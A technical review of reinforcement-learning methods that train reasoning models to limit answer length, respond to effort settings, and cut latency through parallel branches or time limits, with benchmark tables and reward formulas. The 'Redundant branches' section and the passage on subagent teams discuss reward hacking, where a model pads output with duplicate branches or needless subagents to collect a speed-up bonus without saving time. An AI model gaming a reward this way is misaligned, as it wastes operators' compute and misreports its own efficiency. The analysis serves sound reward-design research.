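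L1-Exact scored about 1% below the same base model trained without length control at the same 4,000-token context. L1-Max matched that model, often with up to half the tokens L1-Exact used. Both scored far higher than the original model did when it was cut off at the limit and forced to answer, by 20 to 25 percentage points at 512 and 1,024 tokens.

The length error was about 3% on mathematics. This figure compares the average length with the requested length, so answers that are too long and too short cancel out, and a single answer can miss by much more. The error rose to 20–40% on general knowledge and logic questions, which were not in the training data. An operator who needs a firm limit would still have to enforce it in the serving software.

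At least one developer has used the method in a full-scale model. According to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), Naver trained its Korean reasoning model for about 300 steps on the L1-Exact reward and then about 100 on L1-Max. It used five budgets, from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens, rather than drawing any number up to 4,000.

L1 replaces the choice of $\lambda$ with a choice of length for every request, and users rarely know how many tokens a problem needs.

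### A limit that shrinks during training

The developer can instead choose one length limit for everyone. *ThinkPrune* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cuts off each training answer at a limit and scores what remains. An answer that would reach the right result only after the limit earns 0, and length doesn't otherwise affect the reward.

Starting with a tight token limit would give most answers a reward of 0, so the researchers lowered the limit in stages, from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000. After each stage, they tested the saved checkpoints on the 2022 and 2023 AIME. They kept the checkpoint with the shortest answers among those that retained at least 90% of the original model's accuracy, and continued from there. This threshold determines how much accuracy the model can lose in exchange for shorter answers, so a developer who required 98% would stop at a longer answer length.

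| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 56.8 | 57.4 | 10,355 | 3,574 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 65.7 | 63.2 | 5,914 | 3,370 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.6 | 82.4 | 8,763 | 4,494 |

The figures are averages over four mathematics benchmarks. Only the first model's accuracy rose. It was also the only model that had not been through RL before, so ordinary RL gains probably hid some of the accuracy lost to shortening. DeepScaleR scored 1.5 points higher when the limit was lowered in stages than when training began at 2,000 tokens, but QwQ-32B did slightly better when trained at 2,000 from the start.

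The training limit affects how long the model's responses tend to be but doesn't cap them at test time. The DeepScaleR model whose limit was reduced to 2,000 tokens during training still averaged 5,301 on the AIME when allowed 32,768. Hou and colleagues take this as a sign that the model can still think at length when a problem requires it. It also makes the training limit a poor guide to the largest bill an operator could face.

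### A price that depends on difficulty

A single limit is generous for easy problems and harsh for hard ones. Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Thinking*, adjust the price for each prompt with a method they call the Adaptive Length Penalty. GRPO already samples $K$ answers to each prompt, so the share that are correct, $p$, is available as a free estimate of how easy the prompt is for the current model. The reward is

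$$R = Q - \beta L \max\!\left(p, \tfrac{1}{K}\right),$$

where $\beta$ is the base price per token. With 16 answers per prompt, a problem the model always solves carries the full price, one it solves a quarter of the time carries a quarter of it, and one it never solves carries a sixteenth.

On a mix of three mathematics benchmarks, the trained model used 5.35 times as many tokens on the hardest 30% of problems as on the easiest 30%, compared with 2.41 times for the original DeepScaleR-1.5B and 1.01 times for L1-Exact. On the MATH-500 benchmark, average answer length fell from 2,326 tokens to 646, while accuracy dropped from 81% to 80%.

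It is less clear that the factor $p$ produces this behaviour. The main experiments used $\beta = 10^{-7}$, so the penalty on even a 16,000-token answer was less than 0.002. In a group with both right and wrong answers, differences in correctness are over a hundred times larger, and the penalty therefore has almost no effect. In a group where all the answers are right, $p$ is the same for each, so standard GRPO cancels it along with $\beta$. The pressure to be brief would then come mainly from groups with only right answers, whose prompts are easy by definition, and the model would learn to use fewer tokens on easy problems with or without the factor. Two results fit this explanation. In a separate pair of runs, making $\beta$ ten times smaller lengthened MATH-500 answers only from 679 to 1,063 tokens. Arora and Zanette's gated penalty, which has no explicit term for difficulty, reached a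 ratio of 4.57.

The cancellation also undoes the protection for hard problems. When all 16 answers are wrong, the penalty, though reduced to one sixteenth, still pushes the model at full strength towards the shortest wrong answer. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) describes a variant that penalises only tokens near the maximum length and treats right and wrong answers separately. For right answers, it multiplies the penalty by $p^\gamma$, so at $\gamma = 2$ a problem with a 25% solve rate gets a sixteenth of the normal penalty. Wrong answers get a fixed fraction of the penalty, and answers cut off at the maximum always get all of it, which stops the model from using up the whole allowance on problems it can't solve.

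Xiang and colleagues tested the Adaptive Length Penalty with every answer stopped at 4,096 tokens. The original model scored 22% on the AIME and averaged 3,906 tokens, so the limit must have cut off most of its attempts. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, Liu and colleagues measured 38.75% for the same model on the 2024 exam. The trained model's 24% is therefore an improvement for an operator who stops answers at about 4,000 tokens, but it doesn't show that the model kept the accuracy it could reach with a higher limit.

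A more basic objection to varying the price across problems is that a single price already gets an operator the most right answers from a fixed total of tokens. That total is best used when one more token would add the same expected gain on every problem, and a single price produces this allocation. Hard problems still get more tokens under a single price, provided the tokens help. Lowering the price for hard problems gives them tokens that would have produced more right answers elsewhere, and the price is lowest for problems the model never solves at any length. The lower price makes sense if hard problems are worth more to the operator, or if the model needs long attempts during training to discover how to solve them.

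### An average budget with an adaptive price

LACONIC keeps a single price and adjusts it during training to meet the designer's average budget $B$. Each training step works as follows.

1. The model writes a group of answers to each prompt in the batch, and each answer gets its quality reward $Q$.
2. Each answer gets a cost equal to its overrun as a fraction of the budget, $c = \max\big((L - B)/B,\ 0\big)$, so answers within the budget cost nothing.
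3. GRPO updates the model using the reward $Q - \lambda c$.
4. The price changes according to the batch's average length $\bar{L}$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\lambda + \eta\left(\frac{\bar{L}}{B} - 1\right),\ 0,\ \Lambda\right),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size and $\Lambda$ a ceiling.

This is a primal-dual method, in which one update improves the policy at the current price and the other adjusts the price. With $\eta = 0.01$ and a budget of 2,000, a batch averaging 3,000 tokens raises $\lambda$ by 0.005. If the average stays below 2,000, $\lambda$ falls until it reaches zero, and training becomes ordinary GRPO.

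Step 2 gives short answers no bonus, but step 4 includes them in its average, so they can offset long ones. Liu and colleagues first tried the textbook version, which rewards an answer for every token it stays under budget. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which was already concise, training accuracy fell from 40% to 8% and answers shrank to fewer than 10 tokens, though the model eventually recovered. On DeepScaleR with a budget of 1,500, the textbook version ended at 47.4% accuracy with 3,281 tokens, while the clipped version, which omits that reward, reached 48.3% with 2,119.

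The ceiling prevents the price from making a long right answer worth less than a short wrong one. A wrong answer within budget earns 0, so every right answer has to earn more than that. If $L_{\max}$ is the longest answer training allows, the condition is $\lambda (L_{\max} - B)/B < 1$, which gives the ceiling

$$\Lambda = \frac{B}{L_{\max} - B}.$$

With a budget of 2,000 tokens and a cap of 4,000, the ceiling on $\lambda$ is 1. At $\lambda = 0.4$, a right answer of 3,000 tokens exceeds the budget by half and earns $1 - 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$, while one of 4,000 tokens earns 0.6. If $\lambda$ reached the ceiling, the 4,000-token answer would earn 0, the same as a short wrong one, so a designer would want to keep $\lambda$ somewhat below it. Liu and colleagues mostly used a ceiling of 0.3 in their tests of the step size $\eta$, below the formula's maximum of 0.6. Changing $\eta$ tenfold had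 little effect on accuracy, which stayed between 47.6% and 48.3%.

### What the guarantee is worth

Clipping the cost means that LACONIC no longer solves the original problem exactly, and Liu and colleagues prove a limit on the accuracy this can lose. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy within the budget, $\pi$ the policy LACONIC settles on, and $\lambda$ the final price. Write $R$ for a policy's average quality reward and $C$ for its average clipped cost. Since $\pi$ maximises $R - \lambda C$,

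$$R(\pi) - \lambda C(\pi) \ \ge\ R(\pi^*) - \lambda C(\pi^*),$$

and because $C(\pi)$ can't be negative, the loss $R(\pi^*) - R(\pi)$ is at most $\lambda C(\pi^*)$. The price is at most $B/(L_{\max} - B)$. The average overrun of a policy within budget is largest when a fraction $B/L_{\max}$ of its answers run to the cap and the others have no length at all, which makes $C(\pi^*)$ at most $(L_{\max} - B)/L_{\max}$. Multiplying the two gives a maximum loss of $B/L_{\max}$.

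For a budget of 2,000 and a cap of 4,000, the bound is 0.5, or 50 percentage points of accuracy, which guarantees almost nothing. The intermediate form is more useful. If the price settles at 0.05 and the best policy's overruns average 20% of the budget, the loss is at most one percentage point. The proof also assumes that each policy update finds the exact optimum, which no real training run does.

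### Results and the hidden length penalty

The evidence for LACONIC is therefore its experiments, all of which reward checked correctness in mathematics. Liu and colleagues compared several methods on DeepScaleR-1.5B.

| Method | AIME 2024 | Average of four benchmarks | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 38.75 | 51.06 | 5,176 |
| Plain GRPO | 29.58 | 48.40 | 3,484 |
| L1-Exact | 22.02 | 44.56 | 3,904 |
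| L1-Max | 25.12 | 45.42 | 2,231 |
| ThinkPrune, down to 2,000 | 35.00 | 49.71 | 2,819 |
| LACONIC, budget 2,000 | 34.79 | 50.28 | 2,462 |

LACONIC cut tokens by 52% and average accuracy by only 0.8 points, but scores on some individual benchmarks changed more. The AIME score fell by 4.0 points and the OlympiadBench score by 3.0, while the score on Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, rose by 4.1. Four points on the AIME are little more than one problem, but AIME accuracy also suffered on other models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B dropped from 30.0 to 24.2, and Qwen3-8B scored 30.4 when trained with LACONIC, compared with 37.5 with plain GRPO. A designer who cares about the hardest problems should expect the token savings to reduce accuracy on them.

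Plain GRPO shortened answers by 33% even though it has no cost term, probably because training answers were capped at 4,000 tokens. The original model averaged over 8,000 tokens on the AIME, so the cap would have cut off many attempts at hard problems before they reached an answer, and those attempts would have received a reward of 0. This is effectively the same reward that ThinkPrune uses. LACONIC saved 2,714 tokens, while plain GRPO saved about 1,700 without the cost term.

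Such a cap is easy to overlook because researchers often set it only to save memory. It makes plain GRPO a weak baseline, since the cap alone coincided with a nine-point loss on the AIME. It also makes LACONIC's token penalty hard to interpret, because the cap adds an unstated second penalty, the loss of the full reward at 4,000 tokens. A fair test of a cost term would include a run with a much higher cap and no cost term.

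LACONIC scores 0.6 points higher than ThinkPrune, which also penalises length through a cap, and uses 357 fewer tokens. The performance gain is modest, but LACONIC also works without ThinkPrune's staged schedule and checkpoint rule.

The budget applies only to the training prompts. The model trained with a 2,000-token budget averaged 2,462 tokens on the four test benchmarks and 3,976 on the AIME. If users ask harder questions than those in the training set, responses will exceed the budget, and $\lambda$ no longer adjusts after training to correct this.

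An operator who has promised that almost no request will exceed a limit also needs a constraint on how often requests exceed it, rather than on an average. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) uses the same primal-dual idea to control how often an agent overspends. Each budget the agent may face has its own price, which rises when the share of runs over budget exceeds a tolerance $\delta$ and falls when the share is lower. If the price settles above zero and below any cap placed on it, that share equals $\delta$. Like Arora and Zanette's method, this one omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which would change the gradient of the objective.

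### Several prices in one model

Many commercial models now have an effort setting. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, for example, comes in three sizes with roughly five or six settings each, according to Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*. DeepSeek (2026) gives an unusually full account of how to train one. Its DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash model receives an effort level $b$ from 1 to 100 in the system prompt, the instructions that precede the user's message. During RL, the model answers each problem at several effort levels, and the reward includes a length penalty that depends on the level:

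$$-\min\left\{C_{\max},\ k(b)\,\frac{L}{L_{\text{norm}}}\right\}, \qquad k(b) = k_0\, e^{-(b - b_{\min})/\tau}.$$

Here $L$ is the number of reasoning tokens, $L_{\text{norm}}$ a reference length, $k_0$ the price at the lowest effort level $b_{\min}$, and $C_{\max}$ the largest penalty an answer can receive. The price falls by 63% each time effort rises by $\tau$.

Training compares each answer only with others to the same problem at the same effort level. A long answer at effort 100 is never compared with a short one at effort 25, so the model can learn to behave differently at each level.

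An exponential price has a convenient consequence. Suppose that extra reasoning on a given problem has diminishing returns, so that after $L$ tokens the next one raises the chance of a right answer by $a e^{-L/s}$. A large $s$ means that returns fade slowly. The model does best by continuing until that gain equals the price of a token:

$$a\,e^{-L/s} = \frac{k_0}{L_{\text{norm}}}\, e^{-(b - b_{\min})/\tau}.$$

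Taking logarithms and solving for $L$ gives

$$L = s \ln\frac{a L_{\text{norm}}}{k_0} + \frac{s}{\tau}\,(b - b_{\min}).$$

The preferred length rises linearly with effort, by $s/\tau$ tokens per point. If $s$ is 2,000 and $\tau$ is 25, each point of effort adds 80 tokens. On a harder problem where returns diminish five times more slowly, each point adds 400. The user can therefore adjust length in even steps with a single setting, and the steps are larger on problems that benefit from more thought.

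### DeepSeek's measured curves

| Test | Score at effort 25 | Score at effort 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of eight reasoning benchmarks | 67.1 | 76.3 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (software engineering) | 66.0 | 74.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 82.4 | 90.6 |

These gains took about 2.5 times as many output tokens. Most of the reasoning gain came from the hardest tests. On MathArena Apex, which contains very difficult competition problems, the score rose from 25.3% to 65.6% as the average answer grew from 29,100 tokens to 86,100. On GPQA Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose 1.3 points even though answers at least doubled in length.

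Length increased with effort everywhere, but not in the straight line that the derivation predicts. DeepSeek found that settings between 60 and 80 gave most of the maximum accuracy with less than half the tokens, and that the last step up to 100 made agent runs 1.6 to 1.8 times as long. If length had risen evenly to 2.5 times its starting value, an answer at effort 80 would have been 84% as long as one at 100. DeepSeek presents the derivation as a local approximation and lists several reasons for departures from it, including reward normalisation and the instruction's direct effect on how the model reasons.

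The penalty cap also means that selecting low effort shortens answers on average but doesn't prevent an occasional very long one. Setting $C_{\max}$ below 1 ensures that every right answer outscores every wrong one at the same effort level, and LACONIC's ceiling serves the same purpose. But once an answer reaches the cap, further tokens add no penalty. If the cap is 0.5 and the penalty at low effort is 0.0001 per token, an answer of 5,000 tokens loses as much as one of 50,000. At a fifth of that penalty per token, an answer reaches the cap at 25,000 tokens. Low-effort answers therefore reach the cap soonest, and a model that has passed it on a hard problem no longer has an incentive to stop early.

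DeepSeek's public service offers three settings, low, high and max, at effort levels of 50, 75 and 100. The effect of effort on token use and accuracy depends on the scaffold, the software that gives an agent its tools and instructions. Across three scaffolds, more effort always used more tokens, but accuracy sometimes levelled off or fell at intermediate settings.

In Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the effort setting instead determines how many tokens an attempt may use during training. An attempt that exhausts its budget gets no reward for correctness, and a linear length penalty favours the shorter of two equally correct solutions. This resembles ThinkPrune with a limit that varies by request. The length penalty also applies to failed attempts, which could teach the model to give up quickly, but Reflection AI filtered out tasks on which nearly all attempts failed.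 The finished model solved 41% of DeepSWE tasks at an effort setting of 512. It did better than the version before RL at comparable lengths, so training improved the trade-off between performance and length rather than just exchanging one for the other.

### What users get when they choose

People who choose an effort setting often can't tell whether they chose well. When a model solves a task, they don't see whether a cheaper setting would have solved it too. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compares the setting to a repair the customer can't inspect. The paper tests eight models at all their settings on two sets of exam questions and two sets of agent tasks.

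On tasks that a model solved at every setting, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. For GPT-5.6 Sol on software problems, the average cost of such a task rose from $0.27 to $1.24. More effort lengthened both easy and hard work, much as DeepSeek's answers became 2.0 to 3.1 times as long on every reasoning benchmark. Turning reasoning off did not always save money. With no reasoning, GPT-5.6 Luna made 21.5 calls per task, compared with 5.4 at the low setting, and cost 4.58 times as much.

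At higher settings, models also failed some tasks they had solved at lower ones. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved five tasks at its extra-high setting that it had failed at high, but failed eight that it had solved at high. Each agent task ran only once per setting, and in a follow-up with four runs, such reversals were about as common as chance would produce. They are therefore weak evidence that more effort does harm, and a reason not to read much into a single run.

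Sun and colleagues tested the simple alternative of starting at the lowest setting and switching to the highest only if a check shows that the answer is wrong. For every model and benchmark, this solved at least as many tasks as always using the highest setting, and it cost less for most of the proprietary models. Part of the advantage comes from having two attempts, and the method needs a reliable check. If users have test suites, they don't have to predict a task's difficulty. The models could not reliably choose the right effort level from a task description.

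### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What has to be known in advance | Who decides the trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | A suitable length for each request | The user |
| ThinkPrune | A final limit and an acceptable loss of accuracy | The developer |
| Adaptive Length Penalty | A base price, and a way to check answers | The developer |
| LACONIC | An affordable average length, and training prompts that resemble real use | The developer |
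| Effort levels | A range of prices for the developer, and the needs of the task for the user | The developer sets the range and the user picks within it |

An operator with a fixed computing budget and predictable traffic has the easiest choice. LACONIC requires a target average length, which such an operator can work out from hardware and demand. A company that serves many kinds of customer has no single right price per token, because a student checking homework and an engineer hunting a costly bug value the same accuracy differently. Effort levels suit that company better, preferably with a moderate default, since DeepSeek's last few points of accuracy took the most tokens.

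L1, ThinkPrune, the Adaptive Length Penalty and LACONIC were all tested with rewards based on checked correctness, and some would be easier than others to adapt to a reward based on human preference. The Adaptive Length Penalty needs a solve rate, which a preference model doesn't supply, and ThinkPrune's checkpoint rule would need a measure of preference in place of exam accuracy. LACONIC's price update depends only on length and would work unchanged, but its ceiling on the price is designed for rewards of 0 and 1. If the quality reward is the estimated probability of beating a reference answer, a designer could choose the ceiling as a difference in that probability. With a ceiling of 0.1, an answer twice as long as the budget would need to win at most 10 percentage points more often than one within the budget to earn the same reward.

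## Training for latency with parallel reasoning and time limits

A token penalty counts every token the model writes, but the user's wait depends on the critical path, the longest chain of tokens that must be generated one after another. Suppose a model splits a problem into four branches of 1,000 tokens each, a server generates them at the same time, and the model then writes 500 tokens to join the results. The model has generated 4,500 tokens, but the critical path is only 1,000 + 500 = 1,500. A token penalty would rank this answer below a sequential one of 2,500 tokens, even though the parallel answer reaches the user sooner.

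The example gives two speed-ups. The parallel answer is 3 times as fast (4,500 / 1,500) as writing the same text in sequence, and 1.67 times as fast (2,500 / 1,500) as the sequential answer the user would otherwise have waited for. Papers on parallel reasoning report both kinds of speed-up, but only the second measures time saved.

### Teaching a model to branch

An ordinary reasoning model writes its working as a single stream, so it first has to learn a format for branching. *ThreadWeaver* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a format that runs on standard serving software. The model writes a one-line outline for each branch and stops. The software then sends a separate request for each outline, so the branches run at the same time, without access to each other's text. When all the branches have finished, the software joins their text and the model continues from there. The model can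 branch this way several times in one answer.

The researchers started from Qwen3-8B and trained it in three stages. First, GPT-5 looked for independent steps in 1,000 of the model's own correct solutions to mathematics problems and rewrote them in the branching format, and 959 of the results passed the checks. These rewrites had the benefit of hindsight, since GPT-5 could see the whole solution when it chose where to split. The second stage corrected for this. The model attempted 53,000 problems in the new format, and the researchers trained it on 17,491 of its own answers that were correct and well formed. The last stage was 350 steps of RL with eight answers per problem and the reward

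$$R = Q + Q\,\min(0.5\,\eta,\ 0.2), \qquad \eta = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{path}}}{L_{\text{total}}},$$

where $Q$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $L_{\text{path}}$ is the length of the critical path and $L_{\text{total}}$ counts all the tokens. In the four-branch example, $\eta$ is 0.67, half of that is 0.33, and the cap reduces the bonus to 0.2. A right answer with these branches therefore earns 1.2, a right answer without branches earns 1, and a wrong answer earns nothing.

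Like Arora and Zanette, Lian and colleagues don't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. Dividing by it would cancel the 0.5 in groups where every answer is right.

### What ThreadWeaver saved

The comparison model is the same base model after ordinary sequential RL on the same problems. Its critical path is the whole answer.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, sequential | Accuracy, ThreadWeaver | Tokens, sequential | Critical path, ThreadWeaver | Total tokens, ThreadWeaver |
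|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 78.3 | 79.9 | 19,400 | 16,900 | 21,100 |
| AIME 2025 | 61.6 | 60.5 | 24,600 | 24,000 | 27,300 |
| AMC 2023 | 92.6 | 92.3 | 13,800 | 12,000 | 15,000 |
| MATH500 | 91.8 | 91.4 | 7,200 | 6,400 | 7,700 |
| Minerva Math | 43.9 | 43.7 | 10,600 | 7,300 | 8,400 |
| OlympiadBench | 65.0 | 63.5 | 15,200 | 12,800 | 15,500 |
| Average | 72.2 | 71.9 | 15,100 | 13,200 | 15,800 |

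Accuracy hardly changed, and the average critical path became 13% shorter, a speed-up of 1.14 times. Lian and colleagues also report a speed-up of 1.22 times, but this averages the speed-ups of individual problems, so short problems count as much as long ones. Their headline figure of 1.53 times comes from Minerva Math alone. There the model also wrote about a fifth fewer tokens in total, so parallel branches explain only part of the gain.

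Results on AIME 2025 show why the sequential comparison is needed. Dividing total tokens by the critical path gives an average speed-up of 1.18, but the speed-up over the sequential model was only 1.03. The parallel model used extra tokens to write outlines and to repeat work across branches, which had no access to each other's output.

These are all token counts. The researchers measured elapsed time separately on 50 MATH500 problems. Ordinary decoding on one GPU took 162 seconds per problem, and running the branches across four GPUs took 142 seconds, again a 1.14x speed-up.

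### Dividing a task and trying it several ways

ThreadWeaver mostly splits problems into parts that are needed for the answer. *Parason* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls these subtasks and distinguishes them from trials, in which branches try different approaches because it isn't clear in advance which will work. A geometry solution might compute two distances in separate subtasks and then combine them. Solving a puzzle with four numbers takes trials, most of which fail. The researchers had a language model label the reasoning of nine models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, and found that trials made up more than half of the steps for each model.

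They built their training data from the ThreadWeaver examples, labelled each block as subtasks or trials, and sampled extra branches for the trials. After supervised training, they ran RL on Qwen3-8B with the reward

$$R = -1 + 2Q\big(1 - \alpha z_{\text{path}} + \beta_{\text{sub}}\, z_{\text{sub}} + \beta_{\text{trial}}\, z_{\text{trial}} + b\big).$$

Here $z_{\text{path}}$ is the length of the answer's critical path, in standard deviations above the mean. $z_{\text{sub}}$ and $z_{\text{trial}}$ are the shares of its tokens in the two kinds of branch, standardised in the same way, and $b$ is a capped bonus like ThreadWeaver's. A wrong answer always scores −1. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a right answer loses 0.2 for each standard deviation of extra critical path.

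The researchers ran the training with and without the path penalty. The table shows average results across the two AIME exams and MATH500. Its last column is the product of the two columns before it, so the totals are approximate.

| Training | Accuracy | Critical path | Total ÷ path | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 78.3 | 14,100 | 1.27 | 17,900 |
| Subtask incentive 0.05, no path penalty | 80.3 | 16,600 | 1.75 | 29,100 |
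| Subtask incentive 0.05, α = 0.1 | 78.0 | 13,200 | 1.60 | 21,100 |
| Trial incentive 0.1, no path penalty | 80.4 | 15,700 | 1.71 | 26,800 |
| Trial incentive 0.1, α = 0.1 | 80.3 | 14,500 | 1.72 | 24,900 |
| Trial incentive 0.025, α = 0.1 | 79.4 | 13,200 | 1.46 | 19,300 |

Zhang and colleagues summarise their results as an acceleration of about 1.7, which is total tokens divided by the critical path. Without the path penalty, both that ratio and the critical path rose in every run. In the second row, the model wrote over 60% more tokens than after supervised training. The extra tokens raised accuracy by two points, but the user would have waited longer because the critical path was longer too.

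With the subtask incentive at 0.05, the path penalty shortened the critical path by a fifth but lowered accuracy by 2.3 points. The small trial incentive in the last row gives a better balance, with a path 6% shorter than after supervised training and slightly higher accuracy. The two kinds of incentive led to similar critical paths at the same $\alpha$, which gives little support to the idea that subtask incentives are the ones that reduce latency.

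Both groups started from the same model and used the same collection of problems for RL, so their results can be roughly compared. On the four benchmarks they share, Lian and colleagues' sequential model averaged 81.1% with 16,300 tokens, and the Parason model in the last row averaged 83.8% with a critical path of 12,100 tokens. That is a speed-up of about 1.3 times, though the training recipes differ in other ways.

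Subtask incentives do help when the critical path has a hard limit. With that limit set at 8,192 tokens, the supervised model solved 41.8% of AIME 2024 problems. RL with a subtask incentive of 0.025 raised that only to 45.2%, but an incentive of 0.1 raised it to 60.3%. General improvement from RL can't explain the gap between those two runs. The stronger incentive seems to have moved useful work into parallel branches, of which only the longest counts toward the limit.

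Zhang and colleagues also timed a trained model on AIME 2024. Parallel execution took 188 seconds on easy problems, 336 on medium ones and 487 on hard ones, compared with 304, 465 and 716 seconds for sequential execution, so it was 1.38 to 1.62 times as fast. They don't define the sequential run, but it was probably the same model writing its branches one after another. If so, the timings confirm that the serving software runs branches efficiently, but they don't show how long a model trained to reason sequentially would have taken.

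### Redundant branches

The acceleration bonus depends on a ratio, so a model can raise it by writing more without finishing any sooner. A correct answer of 2,000 tokens with no branches earns no bonus. If the model puts 1,000 of those tokens in one branch and adds two branches that repeat the same work, the total rises to 4,000 tokens and the critical path stays at 2,000. This raises $\eta$ from 0 to 0.5, which is enough for the full bonus of 0.2, even though the user waits just as long and the server generates twice as many tokens.

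Lian and colleagues saw no clear evidence of this. They credit the supervised stages, which taught the model sensible ways to split a problem, and the small, capped bonus. They say a limit of 40,000 tokens per answer also discouraged excessive branching. Their token counts partly support their account. The model wrote only about 5% more tokens than the sequential one, so heavy padding can't have been common. On AIME 2024, its average lengths correspond to a bonus of about 0.1, half the maximum, so it was not fully exploiting the bonus.

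Another run in the same paper looks more worrying. When the researchers restored the division by the standard deviation, the model wrote 30,100 tokens per AIME 2024 problem with a critical path of 18,700. Those lengths correspond to a bonus of about 0.19, nearly twice the main run's, yet the path was longer and accuracy was five points lower. The researchers treat this as a training stability issue. The additional branches may have contained real attempts at the problem, but padding would produce the same pattern. Both runs probably began from the same supervised model. If so, supervised training alone was not enough to limit the ratio.

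They also report a failure in which two branches do largely the same calculation to count the trailing zeros of 42!. The final answer is right, so the reward would have included a bonus for the duplicated work. The absence of clear gaming is therefore good evidence about a weak incentive over 350 steps on mathematics, but much weaker evidence about a larger bonus, a longer run or a model that starts without the supervised examples.

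A reward that only penalised the critical path would give the model no reason to add or avoid redundant branches, because copying a branch leaves the path unchanged. Zhang and colleagues combine this penalty with a capped acceleration bonus and incentives for putting tokens in branches, and a copied branch can raise both. Lian and colleagues considered a path penalty and worried that raw token counts are on a different scale from correctness. Standardising the length within a group, or dividing it by the group's mean, mostly solves this problem.

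Teams of agents raise the same problem with more money at stake. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5 to delegate work to subagents, with one bonus for running them in parallel and another for subagents that finish their tasks. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), the developers reduced both bonuses to zero during training. The bonuses encourage the model to try parallel work early on, but by the end it gains nothing by creating needless subagents. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026), which covers training teams for research tasks, warns that redundant subagents can inflate a measured speed-up and evaluates that figure alongside answer quality, critical path and total tokens. Even useful parallel work can save little time if one branch takes much longer than the rest. In *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of models that direct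 such teams, Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number.

### A deadline instead of a bonus

A time limit avoids the need to define a bonus for parallel work. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a model with 120 billion parameters to work as a small company. One copy acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight specialists, which are copies of the same model with different instructions. They share files and a message board. The reward for the whole team is whatever it has earned on the task when time runs out:

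$$R = \sum_{t \,\le\, T_{\max}} r_t.$$

Training with a time limit works best on tasks where partial progress counts, such as a program scored by the share of tests it passes. For example, if a task has 100 tests and a two-hour limit, an agent working alone at 20 tests an hour would pass 40. A team that spends 20 minutes planning and then passes 40 tests an hour would pass about 67. The team gets a higher reward because it worked in parallel, even though the reward has no term for parallelism, and adding a redundant specialist would not raise it. With a five-hour limit, both would pass all 100 tests and get the same reward. Finishing early earns no extra credit, so the limit encourages speed only when it is tight enough to cut work short.

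Over 200 training steps, Zarov and colleagues raised the time limit from 2 hours to just over 5, so that the model learned on short episodes before long ones. They calculated elapsed time from each agent's record, so that it didn't depend on how busy the training machines were. Reading prompts adds one second per 15,000 tokens, writing adds one second per 50 tokens, and tools add the time they actually took. An agent waiting for another agent's result can't continue until the other agent's clock reaches the time of that result.

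The finished model's teams of eight specialists wrote 4 to 8 times as many tokens as a single agent on 11 of 12 benchmarks, but took 0.7 to 2.6 times as long by this measure. To separate the effect of teamwork from that of extra tokens, Zarov and colleagues also made a single agent keep working until it had written as many tokens as the team. Average scores were similar, but the team took about a third of the time. On a set of olympiad proofs, for instance, the team took 48 minutes per problem and the single agent took 132.

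Teams helped most on work that divides naturally. On JobBench, a set of professional tasks, the score rose from 21.4% for a single agent to 37.0% for the largest team. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the score fell from 48.3% to 41.6%. Teams were also slower on short tasks. Medical questions that took a single agent less than three minutes took a team about three times as long, because the team had to hire and coordinate first.

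It isn't clear how much of this was due to the deadline. The training also penalised teams that hired fewer specialists than they were allowed, which encourages parallel work regardless of the time limit. A run with the deadline but no hiring penalty would isolate the deadline's effect. The researchers also had too little computing power to train a single-agent version on the same tasks for comparison. The experiment does show that a model can learn under such a deadline, and that the resulting system answers faster than one agent using the same number of tokens.

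### Telling the model how much time is left

A model can also pace itself if it knows the deadline. Singh tested this in *Interoception*, a 2026 Stanford course project, using Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Qwen3-4B worked in chunks of up to 128 tokens. After each chunk, a simulator converted the tokens into seconds on an A100, at about 35 milliseconds per token, and the prompt showed the elapsed and remaining time. Each puzzle had a time budget between 1 and 40 seconds. Singh measured pacing by the correlation between the budget and when the model answered.

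| Reward | Accuracy | Correlation with budget |
|---|---|---|
| No RL | 15% | 0.79 |
| Correctness only | 55% | −0.01 |
| Correctness × time score | 41% | 0.16 |
| Correctness + 0.15 × time score | 50% | −0.06 |
| Correctness + 0.30 × time score | 17% | 0.90 |

The time score is 1 for an answer within the budget and falls in proportion after that, to 0.5 at twice the budget. Before RL, the model already kept to its time budgets well. RL on correctness alone made it far more accurate, but it then took 4.3 times its budget on average and never answered 42% of the puzzles.

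Multiplying by the time score was too lenient to prevent this. A right answer at twice the budget still earns 0.5, so running over is worthwhile whenever it more than doubles the chance of success, which is easy when that chance starts at 15%. Adding the time score instead of multiplying by it gave either accuracy or pacing, depending on its weight. Singh also trained the model to pace itself first and then to be accurate, with a KL penalty for drifting from the paced version, but the pacing disappeared at every penalty strength.

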